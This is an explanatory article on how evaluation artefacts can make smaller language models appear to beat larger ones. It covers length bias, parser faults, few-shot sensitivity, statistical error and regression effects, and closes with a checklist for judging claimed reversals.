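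Length affects scores for summaries too. In *BOE-XSUM* (2025), a test of very short summaries of Spanish legal notices, models that wrote longer summaries on average tended to score lower (correlation −0.82). The score was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so the problem isn't limited to measures that count exact matches.

### Judges who prefer longer answers

When a judge picks the better of two texts, by contrast, the longer one tends to win. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared four models' summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This doesn't prove a bias toward length, since a longer summary may also include more of what matters.

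*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with two tests. In one, a judge compares an answer with a longer version that is no better. In the other, it compares a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge whose choices were based only on length would pick the longer text both times. Three of the judges favoured the padded answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, at −0.12. All four picked the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so the three biased judges responded to quality as well as length.

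*AudioJudge* (2025) found the same preference in AI judges of spoken answers, on pairs previously rated as ties. The preference had little effect on the ranking of the models, because ties made up only about 20% of the pairs and the bias didn't favour particular models. It may favour one model when siblings are compared, however. If the larger sibling regularly writes more, as in Hakim's tests, an AI judge may rank it too high and a comparison with short references may rank it too low.

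People have preferences similar to those of AI judges. Earlier research reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that AI judges favour long answers more than people do, but that invented references and rich formatting sway both. In *Text-to-CadQuery*, Xie and Ju (2025) more recently measured how far people judge by appearance. Two doctoral students with engineering-design experience compared pictures of computer-designed parts with pictures of the intended parts. On the 159 pairs where the students agreed, their verdict matched the AI judge Gemini 3 Flash's 89% of the time, but matched a strict check of size, position and structure only 76% of the time. Both accepted some parts with the wrong dimensions.

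### When a small model fits the task

A smaller model can also outscore a larger one because its training matches the test. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* studies relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and writes the relation between them, such as a person's place of birth. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the data set's label. The table shows the average F1 on seven general tests. Each small model has a separate version for each column, tuned on that column's type of prompt.

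| Model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M, fine-tuned | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 27.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.4, not fine-tuned | 69.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, not fine-tuned | 66.2 | – |

The paper highlights the 0.5B model's score of 82.8 against GPT-5.4's 69.3, but only the small model had examples in its prompt. Without them, its lead shrinks from 13.5 points to 2.1, and the 360M model falls behind both frontier models. The fine-tuned Llama 3B model still leads GPT-5.4 by 12.8 points with no examples, so fine-tuning alone can be enough for a smaller model to outscore a larger one.

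RoBERTa, an older kind of model that selects a label instead of writing one, averaged 82.6 with only 125 million parameters after fine-tuning on each test, so size clearly doesn't explain why the fine-tuned models came out ahead. Fine-tuning showed them how labels are used in each data set, while the frontier models had only a list of the labels. GPT-5.4 also ran without reasoning. The result is good evidence for fine-tuning a small model when labelled data exist, but it doesn't show how a fine-tuned frontier model would do.

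Within the Qwen2.5 family, the table shows that the 3B model scored 27.7 without examples, while the 0.5B model scored 71.4. The 3B model often wrote labels that belonged to other data sets in its training mix. With two examples, the models were level. The paper's estimate of the effect of size excludes the failed run. Moving from 0.5B to 3B added 3.7 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.7), but nothing on the general tests when the training data were also general. The equivalent estimate for the SmolLM family is 13.2 points, but its 3B model is also a generation newer. Each version was trained only once, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

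The next table shows how strongly tuning with examples made the models depend on them. It averages F1 over the versions that worked normally:

| Size | Tuned and tested without examples | Tuned with two, tested without | Tuned and tested with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 64.7 | 37.3 | 77.8 |
| 3B | 81.7 | 67.9 | 82.3 |

Compared with models tuned and tested without examples, using examples in both tuning and prompts raises scores by 13 points for the small models and less than 1 for the 3B models. Among only the models tuned with examples, adding examples to the prompt raises scores by more, about 41 and 14 points, because that tuning had lowered their scores without examples by 27 and 14 points. Part of this loss probably occurs because the models never saw prompts without examples during tuning.

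Task-specific training can have a similar effect in translation. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to translate between English and Chinese. On English-to-Chinese translation, the best of them beat the 72B Qwen2.5 model, which had no such training, by more than 3 points on COMETKiwi, a metric that estimates quality without a reference translation.

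### Summaries, translations and code at several sizes

In *QA-prompting* (2025), a study of summarisation, examples almost doubled the score of Llama 3.2 1B, and the improvement shrank as models got larger. Most of the scoring used ROUGE, so the small models may have learned the expected length and style more than how to choose the important points. The paper's own method, which uses question answering to help a model summarise, benefited the larger model more. Compared with ordinary examples, it raised ROUGE-L by 13% for the 1B model and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

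The weaker models didn't gain more from examples when the language was unfamiliar. *FormosanBench* (2025) tested summarization in the indigenous languages of Taiwan. Ten examples lowered most of the Mistral and Llama models' scores but substantially raised GPT-4o's scores in two of the languages, Atayal and Amis. When the examples resembled the test passage, GPT-4o copied their structure and vocabulary, which raises ROUGE scores even if the model understands little of the text.

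Two other studies found no reversal. In *BOE-XSUM*, the three Gemma 2 models wrote the shortest summaries, but the smaller the model, the lower the quality. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) gave Llama 3 models the same supporting material for translating Manchu, an endangered language. BLEU rose from 0.27 at 1B to 1.81 at 3B, 3.05 at 8B and 6.31 at 70B. Part of this trend comes from output form, because it was often hard to extract any translation from what the 1B model wrote. The larger models also made better use of the supporting material.

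In *SynConfRoute* (2026), a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one at filling in missing code, as measured by tests. Without examples, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B solved 64.7% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 54.0% for the 7B model and 64.8% for the 32B model. Running the models at higher numerical precision barely changed the gap between 3B and 7B. One example cut the 3B model's score to 56.8%, because the model copied the example's indentation and code patterns, but it still outscored the 7B model. Four examples raised the 32B model's score by 3.8 points. The examples therefore didn't cause the 3B model's lead over the 7B model, but they did widen the 32B model's lead over the 3B model.

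The reversal doesn't extend to writing whole programs. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) tested the same family on three benchmarks for that task, and the average share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 54% at 1.5B to 59% at 3B and 65% at 7B. The 7B model's weakness therefore seems specific to completion or to the way *SynConfRoute* tested it. *More Than a Score* (2025) reports a much smaller reversal on one test, where the 7B model scored 81.7% and the 14B model 80.0%. Those scores match 49 and 48 correct answers out of 60, so the difference is probably a single problem. The 14B model led by 9 and 15 points on the other two tests.

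Examples can also help models of different sizes about equally. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) tested models on writing code with software libraries they didn't know. Adding examples to the prompt raised the share of tasks solved by 27.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 25.6 for 14B and 24.1 for 32B. The confidence intervals overlap, so the slight decline with size may be due to chance. The examples supplied information that none of the models could have recalled from training, and all three sizes could use it.

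### Equal training and long outputs

When models from the same family are trained the same way for a generation task, the larger ones usually do better. Xie and Ju fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on the same descriptions of mechanical parts, each paired with code that builds the part, and tested them on 8,744 parts. In the table, "right dimensions" means within 5% of the target. The last column comes from an outside benchmark with vaguer descriptions.

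| Size | Invalid output | Shape F1 | Right dimensions | Passed all strict checks | Outside tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4.65% | 0.668 | 69.5% | 43.1% | 74.0% |
| 1.5B | 4.05% | 0.672 | 69.8% | 42.9% | 71.5% |
| 3B | 3.19% | 0.702 | 73.9% | 47.2% | 77.3% |
| 7B | 2.33% | 0.725 | 77.1% | 50.1% | 79.1% |

The 7B model scored best on every measure. The 0.5B and 1.5B models differed little, with the 0.5B model slightly ahead in the last two columns. Neither lead means much, because the first is 0.2 points and the second is on an outside benchmark with only 82 parts. The gains from the last two increases in size are more reliable, since each raised F1 by more than ten times the standard deviation across three training runs of the 0.5B model (0.002).

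Output form also affected scores. Xie and Ju trained another 0.5B model to write the same parts as strings of numbers instead of Python code. It was about as accurate as the 0.5B code model on the main test. On the outside benchmark, it passed 57.0% of the tests, 17 points fewer than the 0.5B code model, whereas going from 0.5B to 7B with code added only 5 points. Code probably did better there because Qwen2.5 had already been trained on Python.

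Some tasks need many different outputs. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models for 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks and counted those that ran without error and behaved differently from the rest. Larger models in the same family produced somewhat more of these programs, and somewhat more variety among good short stories. Smaller models were ahead only after the researchers divided the results by parameter count. That measure strongly favors small models, because a 70B model would need 140 times the variety of a 0.5B model to match it. It is useful for someone generating training data on a budget, but it doesn't show that smaller models score higher.

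The task in Oschinski, Ach and colleagues' *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026) requires even more variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to propose crystals of a certain type that should be especially stable. Of nearly 2 million possible compositions, 3,740 met these criteria. After each proposal, the model received the crystal's estimated energy. The full history stayed in the prompt, so worked examples gradually accumulated there. In 5,000 proposals, GPT-5.4 found 3,577 of these compositions on average, or 96%. When it had to propose all 5,000 at once without feedback, it found far fewer.

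GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did much worse, mainly because they repeated themselves. Mini's repeats outnumbered its hits after 3,300 to 4,500 proposals, so it had found at most about 2,250 targets by then. Nano reached that point slightly earlier. The three models may differ in training as well as size, but the failure fits the earlier evidence that smaller models use very long prompts less effectively. Oschinski and colleagues think mini and nano may be good enough for someone who needs only about 25 candidates, since repetition is much less of a problem in a short list.

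## Telling a real reversal from a measurement error

A smaller model can outscore a larger one because it did the task better or because the test scored its answers more leniently. A July 2026 study by Dwivedi and Soni shows how hard it can be to tell which. They gave five models 200 articles from AG News, a standard test of sorting news into four topics (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The table shows macro-F1 out of 100 for prompts with zero to eight examples. The last row uses scores that Dwivedi and Soni corrected after finding a parser fault.

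| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

With no examples, the 70B model scored 38 points higher than the 8B model. With two examples, the 8B model gained 34 points and the 70B model lost 27, which put the 70B model 23 points behind. This is a reversal only if both models must be given the same number of examples. If each gets the number that gives it the highest score, which is zero for the 70B model, the 70B model leads by 90.7 to 86.6.

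### The parser fault

The 70B model first scored 25.6 with five examples because the parser found no label in 76% of its answers. A second parser cut that failure rate to 2% and raised the score to 78.5. The first parser had made a 12-point loss from adding examples look like a 54-point loss, and the 8B model's 5-point lead look like a 58-point lead. Its failure rate also rose as examples were added, from 19.5% with none, so the parsing error looked like an effect of the examples. The GSM8K parser that read the last number in an answer caused a similar confusion.

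Dwivedi and Soni's explanation of the fault doesn't fit the code they print. They quote a typical failure, a long sentence that ends by classifying an article as "World", and blame the punctuation around the label. But the first parser, as printed, ignores capitals and searches for each label anywhere in the answer, so punctuation wouldn't have stopped it from finding "World". The label also comes more than 20 tokens into the sentence, and the study cut every answer off at 20, so neither parser could have found it.

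The main difference between the printed parsers is that the second also accepts variants such as "Science & Technology", which can't account for the improvement. Of the 200 answers given with five examples, the first parser read 48 and the second read at least 148 more. If the additional answers were all variants of the science label, at most 51 of them could be right, because only 51 of the articles were about science or technology. Adding the first 48 gives at most 99 right answers and a macro-F1 of no more than about 50, compared with the reported 78.5.

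So something else must have changed. The original code may have required an exact match, which "World." with a full stop would have failed. The hosting service's limits had spread the data collection over several days, so some failures may also have been refused requests that a later run filled in. The published details aren't enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

A low failure rate also doesn't prove that the corrected scores are right. If an answer began "This article about the World Cup" and the limit cut it off there, the second parser would record "World" for a sports story. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that examples led the 70B model to write longer, more deliberative answers, the kind a 20-token limit would cut off. Rerunning the test with a higher limit and publishing the raw answers would show how many of the remaining errors were actual misclassifications.

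### What survives from the AG News study

The study also tested each number of examples with only one set, always sorted by topic. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four topics has no example. With five, one topic appears twice. The curve therefore mixes the effect of adding examples with the effects of which topics they cover and which comes last. Any of these effects could cause Llama 4 Scout's zigzag, so the study's explanation that different prompts activate different experts inside the model isn't needed.

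Other tests of Llama models on AG News don't show the same collapse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 500 articles. They took the most probable label as each model's answer, so they needed no parser. Without examples, the 8B model scored 58.5 and the 70B model 57.5. With five examples, the models scored 83.8 and 88.8, averaged over five random sets. The larger model gained more, 31.3 points against 25.3. Its 5-point lead is less than two standard errors, given how much the 8B model's score varied between sets, but the results show no sign that examples harmed the larger model.

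*CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, the same model whose score collapsed. On 500 AG News articles it scored 87.1% with ordinary instructions, 88.8% with optimised prompts that could include examples, and 89.0% with optimised prompts that could not. These scores are limited evidence that examples do no harm, because the optimiser would have discarded harmful ones, and the examples in the winning prompts averaged only about 34 tokens, which leaves little room for more than one article.

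The 8B model's low score without examples is also partly due to the prompt. In *FitCF* (2025), the slightly older Llama 3 8B got 72.4% right on AG News without examples, and fewer than 1% of its answers were invalid. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5 32B slightly outscored the 72B model, 80.7% to 79.1%.

Some of Dwivedi and Soni's conclusions are sound. The best number of examples differs between models. A parser can also change a score more than the effect under study does, so they are right to recommend publishing failure rates next to scores. The 8B model's jump after one example is far too large to be chance, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found a large gain. If the corrected scores are right, the 70B model's drop on this data set is also real.

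The evidence doesn't support Dwivedi and Soni's broader claims. They sort the models into four "regimes", three of which rest on one Llama model each. They treat the 70B model's U-shaped curve as a newly discovered kind of behaviour, but they used only one set of examples per point, so the shape could come from the examples rather than the model. They acknowledge that the results come from one data set and one way of building the prompt. The two dense Llama models also come from different releases, so even a solid reversal between them couldn't be attributed to size alone.

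### How far apart two scores must be

Suppose that model A gets 85% of 200 questions right and model B gets 82% of another 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.82 × 0.18/200) = 0.037

or 3.7 points. A lead of 3 points is less than one standard error, so it is well within what chance produces. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, it comes to

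*n* = 7.85 × *V*/*d*²

where *V* is the variance of the difference for one question (7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84). Here *V* is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.275, and detecting 3 points takes about 2,400 questions per model.

Far fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones. Many questions are easy for both or hard for both, and these don't help show which model is better. Suppose only A is right on 6.5% of the questions and only B is right on 3.5%, so exactly one model is right on 10%. Then *V* = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.099, and about 860 questions are enough. With 200 questions, only A would be right on 13 and only B on 7. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time.

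This paired comparison needs no extra model runs, but it requires each model's answer to every question, and papers often publish only averages. Calculated from the averages alone, the 8B Llama's lead on AG News is about 2.8 standard errors with one example, 5.5 with two and 3.1 with three. With five examples it is 1.3, so that lead could be chance.

Showing that one model gained more from few-shot prompting takes more data than showing that it scored higher, because the comparison involves four noisy scores instead of two. If all the scores are around 85% and each comes from a separate set of questions, detecting a 3-point difference in gain takes roughly twice as many questions per score as detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy.

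Published error bars can also be too small. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

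Randomness in a model's answers adds to the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can help a lot. Many researchers instead set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most probable next token. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In his example of a true-or-false test, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one answer per question, the variance of a question's score is 1/4 at either setting. Averaging many answers reduces it to 1/12 at the normal temperature, but it stays at 1/4 at zero because every repeat gives the same answer.

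Effect sizes need the same scrutiny as error bars. Dwivedi and Soni report a Cohen's *d* of 10.98 for the 8B model's gain. Cohen's *d* divides a difference by the standard deviation of individual results, and it would be 0.8 for right-or-wrong answers at about these accuracy rates. Dividing by the standard error of the whole score, which shrinks as the test gets longer, gives a value closer to the published figure.

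### Why weaker models can seem to gain more

Even if examples helped every model equally, the models with the lowest measured zero-shot scores would tend to show the largest gains. Suppose a model scores 3 points too low on the zero-shot test by chance. Its measured gain is then 3 points too high, because the gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score.

To see how large the effect is, write *e*₀ and *e*ₖ for the errors in the two measured scores. Then

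measured baseline = *S*(0) + *e*₀

measured gain = *G* + *e*ₖ − *e*₀

If the errors are unrelated to the models' true scores and gains, the covariance between these two quantities across models is

Cov(*S*(0), *G*) + Cov(*e*₀, *e*ₖ) − Var(*e*₀)

The first term is the true link between baseline and gain, which researchers want to measure. The last term is always negative. The middle term is zero if the two scores come from separate questions. If they come from the same questions, it is usually positive and offsets part of the last term, because unusually hard questions lower both scores.

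Suppose that every model has the same true gain and that the errors are independent. A line fitted to measured gain against measured baseline then has the slope

−Var(*e*₀) / (Var(*S*(0)) + Var(*e*₀))

With 200 questions and scores near 80%, Var(*e*₀) is about 8 in squared points. If the models' true baselines have a standard deviation of 3 points, the slope is −8/17, or −0.47, so a model that measures 4 points lower at zero-shot will appear to gain nearly 2 points more on average. If the baselines have a standard deviation of 15 points, the slope is only −0.03. The problem is therefore serious mainly when a study compares similar models on a short test. It can't explain the 8B Llama's 34-point gain on AG News, where the standard error of the baseline was only about 3 points.

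Splitting the questions at random removes the spurious negative correlation that measurement error creates between baseline and gain. One half provides the baseline score, and the other provides the gain, calculated from its own zero-shot and few-shot scores. The error in the baseline is then unrelated to the errors in the gain. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. The split doesn't remove the effect of headroom, since a model with a higher baseline still has less room to improve.

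Splitting the questions doesn't help when a fault affects all of them. For example, a label made of several tokens gets a low probability because its tokens' probabilities are multiplied together. A common correction averages over the tokens instead. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's results on AG News, this correction lowered the 8B Llama's zero-shot score from 58.5 to 17.7 but raised its five-example score slightly, from 83.8 to 85.3. The few-shot gain rose from 25 points to 68, although the model, articles and examples stayed the same. Anyone linking gains to baselines should therefore also measure the baseline with a different prompt wording or scoring method from the one used for the gain.

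### Which examples, in which order, in what layout

The choice of examples is another source of error, and adding test questions doesn't reduce it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Order Matters* by giving each model ten sets of examples in ten different orders. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy on AG News with eight examples, in percentage points.

| Model | Changing the order | Changing the examples |
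|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Across all 15 models, scores varied by about 2.7 points on average, whether the examples or only their order changed. The small models' scores varied most, so a single prompt is least reliable for these models, whose gains tend to attract attention.

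The 8B Llama's fall from 83.5 to 55.3 between five and eight examples looks odd next to these figures, since it is about 20 times the variation Li and colleagues measured for that model with eight examples. One possible reason is that Dwivedi and Soni sorted the examples by topic. Only about 1% of the possible orders of eight examples, two per topic, keep each topic together, so ten random orders would probably include none. Running the same eight examples in a few shuffled orders would test this.

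A model that is stable on one test can be erratic on another. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, the same 8B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across orders of the examples and 13.2 across sets of examples. It averaged 32.6% with 28 examples, well behind the 1B model (63.9%) and the 3B model (77.9%). Li and colleagues then tried 128 orders and picked the best one on separate data. This raised the 8B model to 63.7%, still behind the 1B model (67.9%) and the 3B model (79.5%) after the same procedure, so unlucky ordering doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal may still come from the prompt or the scoring, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense measured a macro-F1 of 83.4 for Llama 3.1 8B on DBpedia with only five examples.

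Adding examples can make their order matter less or more, depending on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compared five random orders of the same examples. As the number of examples grew, scores varied less between orders on classification tests but more on reasoning tests.

Layout can matter more than either. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates examples, trying 30 characters, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 16.1 for the 70B version and 45.6 for GPT-4o.

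On MMLU, the 70B Llama model outscored the 8B model whichever character separated the examples in the prompt, since its worst score (64.2%) was higher than the 8B model's best (52.0%). Su and colleagues report that the choice of character can put any model in the lead, but that can't be true of these two. A misleading ranking is more likely between models of similar ability. Gemma 2 9B ranged from 30.8% to 60.2% and Qwen2.5 7B from 41.5% to 65.0%, so a study that used only one character could easily have ranked either model higher. Naming the separating character in the prompt raised average scores, in one case by 28 points.

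The scoring rule can also create or remove a reversal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared the 8B and 70B versions of Llama. With five examples and plain label probabilities, the 8B model beat the 70B model on DBpedia by 83.4 to 80.8. When they corrected for each label's length and for the probability the model gives it when the input is blank or meaningless, the 70B model led by 98.2 to 92.5. On CLINC150, a test of sorting requests into 150 types, the two models were level before the correction, and the 8B model led by 73.1 to 68.5 after it.

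Someone who tries several prompts and reports only the best score will overstate the result. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) tested 60 versions of an opening instruction, some of them just encouragement such as "This will be fun!". With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral 7B's scores ranged from 20% to 50% across these versions on ten mathematics problems, and from 35% to 44% on 100 problems.

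Choosing the best number of examples has the same effect. In the AG News study, Gemini Flash Lite's best score was 3.6 points above its zero-shot score. If examples had made no difference and the errors were independent, the best of five few-shot scores would still be about 2.5 points above the true score on average. The two examples reported as "optimal" for this model may therefore be no better than none.

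### A checklist for claimed reversals

1. Check whether "smaller" refers to total or active parameters, and whether the two models had the same training and ran at the same numerical precision.
2. Find both models' scores without examples, to see whether the examples caused the reversal.
3. Ask whether both models used the same prompt or each used its own best one, and who the prompt was written for.
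4. Look for the share of unreadable answers, separately for each model and each number of examples. Read some raw answers, and check whether a token limit cut them short. For generated text, look for a second metric.
5. Count the questions, and the questions on which exactly one model was right. A lead of 3 points on 200 questions is weak evidence even with a paired test.
6. See how many sets of examples, orders and layouts the researchers tried. The lead should be large compared with the variation between them.
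7. Make sure that the researchers chose the prompt and the number of examples on different questions from those they report.
8. If the claim is about gains, check whether it also holds for errors removed and log-odds, and whether the baseline and the gain came from separate questions.
9. Look for another team's result on the same models and task. A different prompt and a different parser are unlikely to share the same fault.
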